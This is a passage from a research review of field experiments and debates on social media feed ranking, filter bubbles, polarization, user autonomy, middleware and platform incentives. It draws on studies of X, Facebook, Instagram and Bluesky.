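Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% vs. 14.6%) and of posts from political activists (27.3% vs. 21.5%), but a smaller share of posts from news organizations (11.3% vs. 26.7%). People who had switched to the algorithmic feed then followed more conservative accounts, especially those of activists.

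These choices carry over to the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, the share of posts by conservative accounts in a participant's chronological feed would have been 9 percentage points higher than if the participant had never switched it on, a 60% increase from roughly 15% to 24%. Someone who then switched the algorithm off would still see those accounts' posts. People who started on the algorithmic feed had presumably followed such accounts long before the study, and they kept following them after the switch.

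The explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off, so the claim about persistence combines results from two groups. Those who had actively chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it. The analysis of followed accounts also used data from 2,387 participants, only 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed.

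If the explanation is right, removing the algorithm alone will achieve little if it is done late, because users already follow accounts the algorithm suggested. Re-rankers that treat every post from a followed account as relevant have the same problem. A platform might have to change which accounts users follow, for example by inviting them to review those they first found through recommendations, but no experiment here has tested this.

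Interventions can still work on people who already use a platform. Piccardi and colleagues changed the feelings of existing X users, and Stray and colleagues did the same with established users of three platforms. Their interventions were based on the content of posts. A chronological feed keeps a hostile post from a followed activist and may put it at the top, while a re-ranker that detects hostility can move it down regardless of who wrote it.

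A chronological feed is a blunt in-process remedy because it removes all posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and it doesn't necessarily weaken a filter bubble. Among Democrats, conservative content made up 9.3% of the political posts in the algorithmic feed but only 5.4% in the chronological one, so switching the algorithm off would have reduced their exposure to conservative views. Among Republicans and independents, conservative content fell from 54.2% to 52.4%, so other views made up a slightly larger share.

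### The 2020 experiments at Meta

In the best-known test of switching off a feed algorithm, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. The change substantially altered the political content users saw and lowered engagement, but it had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. A companion experiment that removed reshared posts also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

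The X experiment suggests a narrower reading of these results than the one many readers adopted, which was that feed algorithms have little political influence. The Meta study only tested switching the algorithm off. On X, switching it off also had no effect on attitudes, but switching it on did. Switching Facebook's algorithm on might still not have changed anyone's views, because the two companies' algorithms promoted different content, and X in 2023 had a new owner and a more political user base.

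In the switching experiments, affective polarization did not change in either direction. An earlier study of the same platform, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025), seems to conflict with that result. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would show each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, then had the users rate both sets. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other side and made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side.

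The results probably differ because Milli and colleagues measured reactions to particular tweets, while Gauthier and colleagues measured general feelings after weeks of use. A tweet can make someone briefly angry at the other party without changing how warmly they rate that party a month later. Piccardi and colleagues likewise found a change in anger when they measured it in the feed, but not in the final survey. Studies that measure only immediate reactions may therefore overstate how much a change in ranking affects lasting attitudes.

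### Whether opposing views backfire

Several experiments tested the most obvious remedy for a filter bubble, which is to show people more content from the other side. The main worry is that this will harden the views people already hold.

The evidence for backfire comes mostly from an experiment that Bail and colleagues published in 2018. They paid American Twitter users to follow an account that passed on messages from the opposing side. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, Republicans became more polarized, and Democrats showed a trend in the same direction that was not statistically significant. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* discusses this result alongside evidence that online echo chambers are smaller than offline ones. If people already meet many opponents online, exposing them to more would not obviously help.

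Levy found the opposite in 2021. After social media users were asked to subscribe to news outlets with opposing political views, the gap between how warmly they felt toward their own party and the other party narrowed by 0.96 points out of 100, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Both experiments changed which accounts people followed, and so which posts could reach their feeds, but not the recommender's scores or its finished list.

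The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different outcomes. Bail and colleagues measured how liberal or conservative people's policy views were. Levy found that the outlets made people dislike the opposing party a little less, but found no evidence that they changed political opinions. The studies also used different sources. The messages in Bail and colleagues' experiment came from the other side's politicians and opinion leaders, and may provoke a defensive reaction that an ordinary news report doesn't, particularly in people who have already learned to distrust those leaders. This matches Nguyen's prediction for members of echo chambers, though neither experiment measured distrust in a way that would test it.

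Later experiments provide little evidence of a general backfire effect. In the three-month Facebook experiment described earlier, published by Nyhan and colleagues in 2023 as part of the Meta project, showing users less from like-minded sources did not significantly change any of the main outcomes. The intervention was in-process if Meta built the demotion into each post's score, and post-processing if Meta reordered a finished list.

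Liu and colleagues also found, in an experiment on a copy of YouTube, that the mix of suggestions barely changed attitudes. But the sessions were short, and Stray and colleagues caution that findings from simulated platforms may not apply to normal use. In their own experiment, adding news from outlets with varied leanings reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, close to the effect Levy found, but it also worsened people's experience of the platforms.

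These experiments suggest that more content from the other side usually has little or no effect and occasionally hardens views. The choice of source probably matters more than the share of opposing items. A re-ranker that maximized the cross-cutting ratio would score an insulting post by an opposing politician and a careful report in an opposing newspaper as equally good additions, although the experiments suggest that people would react to them differently.

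### Time spent and other engagement

The effects on engagement vary with the platform and the kind of change. The most direct evidence of lost engagement comes from an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán, McCrosky and Stalinski (2025), in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. This filtering is a form of post-processing. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. On Facebook, daily time fell by about 9%, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025). The content users posted also became less toxic.

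The mix of topics hardly changed, so a loss of interest in the remaining subjects does not seem to explain the drop. The researchers also ran a survey experiment, which suggested that toxicity makes people curious. People may therefore spend longer with toxic content without being better off.

The reported effect on engagement in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment changed between versions of the paper. The 2024 draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found no significant effect on time spent, number of sessions, or the rates at which people liked and reshared posts. Accounts of the published paper report a small drop in engagement. According to ScienceBlog, participants who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they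 saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes.

Total engagement can fall while the engagement rate rises. If someone who used to see 100 posts and like 5 now sees 80 and likes 4.4, the number of likes has fallen by 12%, but the rate has risen from 5% to 5.5%. A study has to report both figures to show that people reacted less overall but more often to what they saw.

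In Stray and colleagues' experiment, re-ranking reduced active time by 0.37 minutes (22 seconds) a day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes (12 seconds) on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes (19 seconds) on X. Diverse Approval was the exception, since it reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two platforms. The increase on X suggests that X's own ranking does not maximize time spent, at least for desktop users, so an outsider's re-ranking can sometimes increase it.

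Hiding toxic posts reduced time spent much more than re-ranking did, but it is unclear why. Hiding leaves users less to read, whereas re-ranking keeps the posts available further down and may put something interesting in their place. The experiments also ran in different years with different users, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the method.

Feed switching has a clearer effect on engagement than on toxicity. Switching X's algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while the chronological feeds in the Meta experiment lowered it. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms' own experiments also consistently find substantially higher long-run retention and time spent with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones.

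The experiment that hid toxic posts also gives some evidence on the feedback loop. According to ProMarket, the ranking algorithm kept selecting as much toxic content for treated users as for the control group, so the extension had to keep hiding it. If this is typical, the benefit of a third-party filter would disappear soon after the user uninstalled it. But the extension changed the behaviour of only a few users, and a platform's model learns from all of them. If the platform had filtered every feed, toxic posts would have collected far fewer clicks and replies, and the next version of the model might have scored them lower.

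### Field tests of a changed scoring formula

All the re-ranking experiments on commercial platforms took the platform's list as given. An experiment on Bluesky went further, because users of that network can build feeds with their own scoring. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election and assigned each at random to one of three feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes them:

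- an engagement-based feed, modelled on the ranking of platforms such as X, that showed the posts most likely to attract reactions
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed that gave less prominence to people who post very often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive dialogue more likely

The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that they overestimated partisan animosity, but this does not show that they themselves disliked the other party more.

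The diversified feed consistently contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one, and its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more. The feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

This experiment is the closest field evidence to the in-process methods, because the researchers changed how posts are ranked. But Brady and colleagues designed the scoring themselves to limit the influence of extreme users, much as a platform might change the weights in its formula. Most in-process methods instead add a penalty to the training loss and let the model find new scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of λ in practice. The researchers also compared their feed with an engagement-based feed they had built, which may differ from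 any commercial platform's feed. Finally, Bluesky's users lean left, which limits the supply of opposing posts under any formula.

The term "societal objective functions" also suggests more than the experiment behind it tested. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) proposed that recommenders should optimize for democratic attitudes as well as engagement, which would be an in-process change. Their experiment used post-processing, moving hostile posts down or replacing them in feeds prepared for the study. Both methods reduced partisan animosity without lowering engagement or satisfaction. Warning labels on the same posts did not reduce animosity overall, and some conservatives saw them as a threat to free speech. The results support the choice of goal, but the study did not test the in-process change.

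Milli and colleagues also considered ranking tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. Applying this ranking to the tweets they had collected reduced angry and hostile content but risked reinforcing echo chambers, because people tended to prefer tweets from their own side. They calculated these results from existing ratings, and nobody used a feed ranked this way.

Platforms change their own ranking formulas. Meta, for example, put less weight on shares and comments when ranking political posts and extended the change worldwide in 2022. But once a change reaches every user, researchers have no control group for measuring its effect on attitudes.

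No published field experiment appears to have retrained a recommender with a penalty on one-sidedness and then measured what users saw, felt and believed. The claim that in-process methods give more diversity than post-processing for the same loss of accuracy therefore rests on logged data and simulations. Outsiders cannot retrain the models behind Facebook or X, but Bluesky's open design would let them compare the two approaches directly. They could randomly assign one group of users to a feed trained with the penalty and another to the ordinary feed, re-ranked to match the first feed's cross-cutting ratio.

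## User autonomy

People who joined the field experiments had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, but users of a platform that retrains or re-ranks for diversity usually have not agreed to such changes. The platform could make their feeds more varied, and even improve how they feel, while taking a decision away from them. People often argue that post-processing respects users more, because a platform can show them the change and let them turn it off. The strength of this argument depends on what autonomy means.

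### Three meanings of autonomy

In the simplest sense, people have autonomy when they get what they choose now. In the four-article example, a user who clicks on articles that match their views gets A, B and C, and an intervention that replaces C with D overrides that choice.

Autonomy can also mean getting what one would endorse on reflection. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed accounts of this kind, in which people can act on a desire and still wish they did not have it. Someone may open every angry post about the other party but, when asked the next day, want fewer of them. In the study by Milli and colleagues, however, people tended to want tweets from their own side, so a platform can't assume that people would endorse a more balanced feed on reflection.

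A third meaning of autonomy is the ability to notice, understand and refuse an influence. It concerns how a feed is produced, regardless of what it contains. If a platform secretly moves D up the list, a user who would have wanted D anyway still lacks autonomy in this sense.

The meanings of user autonomy can conflict. Someone who deliberately sets a slider to show only posts they agree with gets what they choose and controls how the recommender influences them, but may later regret the setting. Researchers also need different evidence for each meaning. Clicks reveal current choices and surveys can reveal reflective ones, but to measure the power to refuse, researchers have to check whether users know about a control and whether it works.

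### Why a separate layer seems easier to refuse

The argument for post-processing relies on the power to refuse:

1. Autonomy requires the power to refuse an influence.
2. To refuse an influence on a feed, users must know about it and have an alternative without it.
3. A re-ranker works on a list that already exists, so a platform can show both versions and let users switch the re-ranker off.
4. A new training objective replaces the old scores, so users have no earlier list to compare or return to.

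MMR with α = 0.7 and a training penalty with λ = 2 both produce the list A, D, B. With MMR, an app could add a note that D has moved up from fourth place and a button that restores A, B and C. The penalty changes the scores themselves, so the app cannot tell from them that D would have come last at λ = 0.

The weakness is that steps 3 and 4 concern what a platform could offer, while users' autonomy depends on what it does offer.

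| Case | Can users notice it? | Can they understand it? | Can they refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden re-ranker | Hardly | No | Only by leaving |
| Opt-in slider | Yes, if they find it | Mostly | Yes, it is off until they use it |
| Default with an opt-out | Only if the platform announces it | If the platform explains it | Yes, if they find the switch |
| Retrained model with a user setting | Yes, if they find the setting | Its effect more than its workings | Yes, within the range on offer |

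Only engineers can easily remove a hidden re-ranker, and users are unlikely to detect one on their own. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74.2% of all participants, control groups included, reported that the extension had no impact on their experience of X.

An opt-in slider leaves the decision entirely to users, but it changes nothing for people who never touch it. Someone who doesn't know their feed is one-sided has no reason to look for a remedy, so the slider will mostly attract people who already want variety.

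A default with an opt-out also reaches users who would not opt in. People who keep a default may approve of it, may not care or may not know they can opt out, so a low opt-out rate is weak evidence of consent. A platform could strengthen that evidence by announcing the change in the feed and asking users again after a few weeks.

Contrary to step 4, users can control an in-process intervention if the retrained model includes a setting for it. Cofair offers five levels of fairness, and the news prototype by Kapoor and colleagues has sliders. Both are in-process, and users could compare the results and turn the intervention down. A platform could also keep the old model running for anyone who refuses the new one, but it would have to pay to maintain both.

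Facebook's "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons also let users express preferences. Meta (2022) trained a model to predict users' preferences from the relatively few responses and added it to a recommender that already used thousands of signals. Users cannot tell how much their responses affect their recommendations.

Switching off a re-ranker does not fully undo its effects. Earlier clicks on D still shape the next base model, and users may keep following accounts they found while the re-ranker was on, as they seem to have done on X.

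Post-processing makes it easier to let users compare recommendations with and without the intervention and turn it off, but doesn't guarantee either option. It gives users the most control when a browser extension does it, since they install the extension themselves and can remove it.

### Commands that change the scores

In-process systems can also respond to users directly. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *User-controllable Recommendation Against Filter Bubbles*, designed a recommender that warns users when their recommendations have become narrow and then accepts four commands:

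- more items that another group likes, such as teenagers
- fewer items typical of the user's own group, such as people aged 30
- more items from a category the user names
- fewer items from the category that dominates the user's history

Changing the age in a user's profile from 30 to 18 has little effect by itself, because the model has also learned a vector for that individual from past behaviour, and the vector still reflects the old tastes. The system therefore computes each score twice, with and without the individual vector, and mixes the results:

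new score = (1 − c) × score with the vector + c × score without it.

The control strength c runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a video popular with teenagers scores 0.4 with the vector and 0.7 without it, while a video like those the user has watched before scores 0.6 with it and 0.4 without it. At c = 0, the familiar video ranks first. At c = 0.5, the video popular with teenagers ranks first, with a score of 0.55 against 0.50.

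For commands about categories, the system also adds a bonus:

final score = new score + b × r.

If the user names a category, r is 2 for its items and 1 for all others. If the user wants less of the dominant category, r is 0 for its items and 1 for all others. In the four-article example, with c = 0, a command for fewer agreeing articles would bring D into the top three once b exceeds 0.20.

None of this requires retraining, which Wang, Feng and colleagues consider too slow and resource-intensive for responding to user commands. The mixing step is still an in-process intervention, and the bonus is conventionally classed as one too.

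The tests used logged data on videos, films and books. They measured isolation with an index that is 0 if two groups get the same recommendations and 1 if they share none. On the video data, the command to escape one's own age group lowered the index from 0.108 to 0.078, while recall rose slightly, from 0.0758 to 0.0767. A standard diversity re-ranker lowered the index only to 0.103. With a second base model, the index fell by a third, but recall also fell slightly.

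On the film data, asking for less of the dominant category cut that category's share of the top ten from 60% to 25% and raised recall from 0.066 to 0.077. A simpler version that used only the bonus cut the share to 10%, with a recall of 0.076. So most of the accuracy gain seems to come from knowing what the user wants, and a re-ranker could use that information too.

Naming a category raised recall to 0.21, but the test made this easy. It included only users whose main category later changed, and the commands were simulated, each naming the category the user went on to choose. A command can also create a new bubble. In the book data, almost every recommended book came from the requested category, and the average number of categories on a list fell from 3.0 to 1.0. Giving users what they asked for in this way serves autonomy in the first sense but not diversity.

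Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) tested with real users whether such controls help people notice a filter bubble. For *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, they built a political news recommender that shows users the topics and political leaning it has inferred for them and lets them ask for more articles on a topic or from a political side. Compared with a traditional interface, this one made people more aware that they were in a filter bubble, but its effect on what they read varied with their preferences. Some people seem content to stay in a bubble after they notice it.

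### No neutral feed to return to

DiResta and Kramer (2026) write in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place." Switching off a re-ranker returns users to the base model, which reflects other decisions that nobody asked them about, such as how much a reply counts compared with a like. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

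An engagement-based feed also influences users, so a platform can't defend it merely by saying that it leaves them alone. Some influences may still be more acceptable than others. A feed trained on clicks at least responds to what users do, whereas a target of 20% opposing articles comes from someone else's view of what they should read. People may reasonably object more to a platform that tries to change their political reading than to one that tries to hold their attention, or the reverse.

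### Who decides what people should read

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since *Republic.com* (2001) that a democracy needs citizens to encounter material they did not choose in advance and to share some experiences. On this view, consumer satisfaction is a poor standard for a system that also informs voters, partly because people's preferences depend on what they have had the chance to see. Natali Helberger, Kari Karppinen and Lucia D'Acunto made a related case in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (2018), using democratic theory to explore how recommenders could widen exposure. Theories of democracy differ on the goal. A liberal theory gives most weight to people's own informed choices, while a deliberative one calls for exposure to opposing arguments.

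Opponents object to platforms or states making these decisions for adults. Wang and colleagues wrote in a 2022 paper that "users have the right to decide whether to mitigate filter bubbles". The communication scholar Jean Burgess defends Bluesky's controls, which let people avoid certain political views as well as hate speech and harassment, against critics who expect them to produce echo chambers. Another concern is who gets the power to decide which positions count as sides and how much of each is enough. A government that can require balance can also influence how a platform defines it.

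Much of the dispute is about whether a person's reading is only that person's business. If people vote on a tax after hearing only one side, others bear some of the consequences, so respect for the reader's autonomy isn't enough to decide whether to intervene. Opponents of intervention can reply that democracies have always let people buy a single partisan newspaper. The strength of this reply depends partly on whether readers chose one-sided content, as a newspaper buyer does, or received it without knowing.

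The field experiments mostly found that additional opposing content changed attitudes little or not at all, and such a small benefit is a weak basis for overriding what users want. A default that users know about and can turn off is easier to justify. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler recommend this approach in general, steering people through defaults while making it easy to opt out. Whether such a default respects autonomy depends on how well opting out works.

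### Controls on the large platforms

Most of the newer controls concern topics. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes how Instagram uses AI to list the topics a user seems to like, based on recent activity. The user can remove topics, add others and say what they want to see less of. Instagram introduced these controls for Reels, its short videos, in late 2025 and extended them to the main feed in June 2026. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) notes that users can't ask for fewer ads or for more posts from accounts they follow.

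Other controls accept plain language. In February 2026, Meta's text-based network Threads let users make requests to the algorithm in public posts that begin "Dear Algo". A private version followed in June, with requests that last one, three or seven days, according to the Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*. In October, Facebook added a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*.

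Meta has since explained part of the mechanism on Facebook. When a user adds an interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). If that weight enters the scoring formula, as the description suggests, this is an in-process control that any user can operate. It would then be another counterexample to the claim that only a separate layer can be adjusted.

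The time limits favour the platform's estimate of what users want. A request for less stressful news on Threads lapses after a week at most, while the recommender keeps learning from clicks automatically. Platforms also have their own reason to offer such tools, which Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes as a way to boost engagement by showing people what they are most likely to consume.

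Topic controls do little about one-sidedness. None of these tools has a setting for viewpoint, so someone who asks for more posts on immigration may get more posts they agree with. Users also can't easily tell how the feed is chosen. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* states that several models work together and that the models and their input signals change frequently, so even a user who has studied the topic list can't predict the feed.

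Audits can test whether a control works as labelled. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran controlled experiments in TikTok's mobile app using both implicit and explicit signals. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to reduce an unwanted topic, but TikTok places the option where users would not expect it. Once accounts stopped marking videos, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. Users have much less autonomy when they must keep marking videos to avoid a topic than they would if the control had a lasting effect.

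### Middleware

Users could replace a platform's recommender instead of adjusting it. Under a proposal called "middleware," outside providers would rank or moderate a platform's content, and users would choose among them. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes Bluesky's custom feeds, introduced in 2023, as the first large-scale use of middleware for recommendations.

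*Paper Skygest* (2026) explains that when someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a server that the feed's operator runs or rents, and the server returns a ranked list of posts. The operator can draw on public posts from the whole network, so unlike a re-ranking browser extension, a custom feed can include posts that the platform's own feed left out.

Supporters hope that competing providers would let communities apply their own values. A civil rights group could offer one ranking and a trusted newspaper another. Governments would also find it harder to suppress speech by putting pressure on a few companies. Critics raise several problems:

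- Outside providers need user data, which creates new privacy and security risks.
- Someone has to pay for the servers and the work.
- Small providers may be unable to match the personalization people are used to.
- Choosing among many feeds can confuse or tire users.

Computing cost may be the smallest of these obstacles, at least on a small network. Willison (2026) describes a hobbyist who runs a personalized Bluesky feed on a gaming PC in their living room for about $30 a month, and who estimates that the machine could serve all of Bluesky's roughly one million daily users with the cheapest algorithm found to work. Labour is harder to sustain. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and found that creators work mostly as unpaid hobbyists, get little feedback and lack the detailed interaction data that Bluesky holds. Some did not fully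 understand the text filters in their own feeds, so choosing an outside provider does not ensure that anyone can explain what the feed shows.

Few people seem to use the option. In 2024, about 139,000 of Bluesky's 5 million users, or 2.8%, had liked at least one custom feed, according to *Bluesky* (2024). In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues found 88,302 feeds, of which 44% had no likes. The rest had a median of three likes, and only 121 had more than 1,000. The feeds had about 1.32 million likes in total, and the researchers found 33.2 million accounts on the network, so fewer than 4% of accounts had liked any feed. Likes are an imperfect measure, because people can use a feed without liking it and many accounts are inactive.

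Better tools may raise these numbers. Bluesky's app Attie lets people build a feed by describing it in ordinary language, as Perez reports in *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*. MySky, a feed developed by Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, puts its settings in one panel. Users decide what share of posts comes from followed accounts, posts those accounts liked, familiar authors and topics, and what is popular. They can also change how much predicted engagement and constructiveness count in the score, and see the penalties for repeated authors and topics.

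The panel therefore covers the candidate set, the scoring formula and the post-processing step, and users do not need to know which is which. DiResta and Kramer report more than 60,000 daily users, around 6% of Bluesky's daily total if Willison's April figure still holds. This count does not measure how many users have moved a slider, and any who have not are relying on MySky's defaults instead of Bluesky's.

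Middleware mainly helps users refuse a platform's ranking, but they can also use it to narrow their feeds. A hobbyist's feed that uses collaborative filtering can be as one-sided as a large platform's. A partisan group could offer a feed that excludes opposing views, and users could freely choose to subscribe to it.

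## Platform incentives and the law

Few people replace a platform's feed with middleware, so for most users any remedy depends on what platforms choose to do and what governments make them do. A common prediction is that platforms will choose post-processing if they act at all:

1. Platforms sell advertising, so they earn more when people use them more.
2. A new training objective changes the scores behind every list, so a mistake could lower engagement across the whole service.
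3. Engineers can add a re-ranker without retraining anything, try it on 1% of users and remove it the same day.
4. A platform under pressure to widen its feeds will therefore add a re-ranker and leave its training objective alone.

The changes that platforms are most willing to make may also be the least likely to last, because they are easy to reverse. If engineers can remove a re-ranker in a day, executives can drop it as soon as it costs money or public attention moves on.

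### How much safer a re-ranker is

Steps 2 and 3 describe a newly trained model well, but engineers can raise a weight in a scoring formula and restore it as quickly as they can remove a re-ranker. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a recent example from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Bier wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, so a month earlier X had boosted its reply prediction 15-fold for posts from friends. He said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. That figure comes from the company's side, but the example suggests that changing a weight can affect what people see within about a month.

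A platform can also limit the risk of a retrained model by testing it on 1% of users while the old model serves everyone else. This is slower and more expensive than testing a re-ranker, because the platform has to train and run two models and the new one learns from a log that mostly comes from the old one.

Removing a temporary intervention may not restore the earlier feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a short campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' behavior during the campaign, and their engagement and the mix of categories in their feeds stayed different after it ended. The campaign addressed users directly rather than re-ranking their feeds, but clicks on re-ranked items are logged in the same way.

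### Changes that Facebook made and withdrew

Facebook provides the best-documented cases of what happens after a platform intervenes. After the November 2020 US election, false claims about the result spread widely on the platform. Employees proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers, and Mark Zuckerberg agreed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that posts from CNN and NPR became more visible, while those from hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Executives replied that they had always meant it to be temporary, and Facebook soon confirmed that it had reversed the change, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald.

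In another case from the same month, Facebook weakened a remedy without dropping it. The company had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained a model to predict the answers. When it demoted posts with a high predicted chance of being bad, users saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce how often users opened Facebook, and the company approved it. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

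The longest case concerns political posts in general. In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced tests that would show people less political content. They said such content made up about 3% of what Americans saw on Facebook. From August 2021, the tests also gave more weight to predicted negative feedback. The lower weights on comments and shares that Meta made global in July 2022 grew out of these tests.

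Facebook had also tried a harsher demotion, described in internal documents that The Wall Street Journal later obtained. Users were less satisfied and donated less through the platform's fundraising tool, and Zuckerberg ended the programme by late June 2022, according to Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* reports that usage also fell, although the company at first seemed willing to accept that. According to an internal presentation, the demotion was probably also affecting "content users do want to see". Social Media Today adds that views of publishers Facebook rated as high-quality fell more than views of outlets users trusted less.

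In January 2025, Meta reversed its policy on recommending political content across all its platforms. Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called it "impractical to draw a red line" around political content. Engadget interprets the change as one of several meant to win favour with Donald Trump, then president-elect. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* (2025) now says the company will treat political posts more like other posts.

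These cases support the claim that platforms abandon interventions they can easily reverse, but they do not show that post-processing interventions are more likely to be dropped than in-process ones. Facebook withdrew both the quality boost and the lower weights on comments and shares, which were in-process interventions because they changed posts' scores. Like a re-ranker, they had settings that Facebook could adjust. A penalty built into a trained model would take longer to remove, but a company could retrain the model without it, probably within weeks.

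The cases also weaken the prediction that platforms will avoid large in-process changes, since platforms will evidently accept the disruption when they expect to benefit. In 2018, Facebook overhauled its whole feed to favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reports that BuzzFeed's chief executive blamed the overhaul for holding back the company's articles on self-care and animals.

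None of these interventions aimed to show people opposing views, and the public knows about them mostly through leaks and announcements. Quality rules that platforms adopted quietly and kept would be much less visible in the public record, so such changes probably last longer than they appear to.

### What engagement rewards

The first premise, that platforms earn more when people use them more, is hard to dispute, but "use" can mean clicks, time spent or repeat visits, and a remedy can lower one while raising another. People also react to things they do not want.

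The Twitter audit in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* shows most clearly the gap between what keeps users on a platform and what they want to see. The algorithm amplified hostility towards the other political side and selected tweets that expressed more anger than those in a chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Users rated the algorithm's tweets as slightly more worth seeing overall (0.06 standard deviations), but its political tweets as less worth seeing (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform.

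Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the source of such a gap. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed an extension that recorded their algorithmic feed and the feed of accounts they followed. Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect a user's values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

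The conflict came mainly from replies, which people wrote to posts that went against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, but under the weights that X published in 2023, a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. Even if all the other interactions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the weighted total. X may have used different weights by late 2024, and the study is observational, so this calculation illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, possibly because there were more right-wing posts or because Democrats were more willing to argue with such posts.

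This evidence fits poorly with the model in which a platform gains by minimizing disagreement. X's recommender seems to have promoted disagreement because arguing is a form of engagement. It may have shown some users more opposing posts than they would have seen from a recommender trained on what they value. In Nguyen's terms, that could weaken a filter bubble while giving people in an echo chamber new reasons to distrust outsiders.

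Replacing engagement with stated preferences brings its own problem, since people tended to want tweets from their own side. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets this way, hostility towards the other side hardly changed. They also tested a version that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the one without hostility to the other party. This greatly reduced hostile content without adding tweets from the user's own side. They had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with a full candidate set might do better.

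Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein warns that it could lead to feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026).

### What platforms lose by removing what holds attention

A platform loses a lot of usage if it abandons engagement ranking altogether. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms. In the 2020 Meta experiments, chronological feeds cut time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

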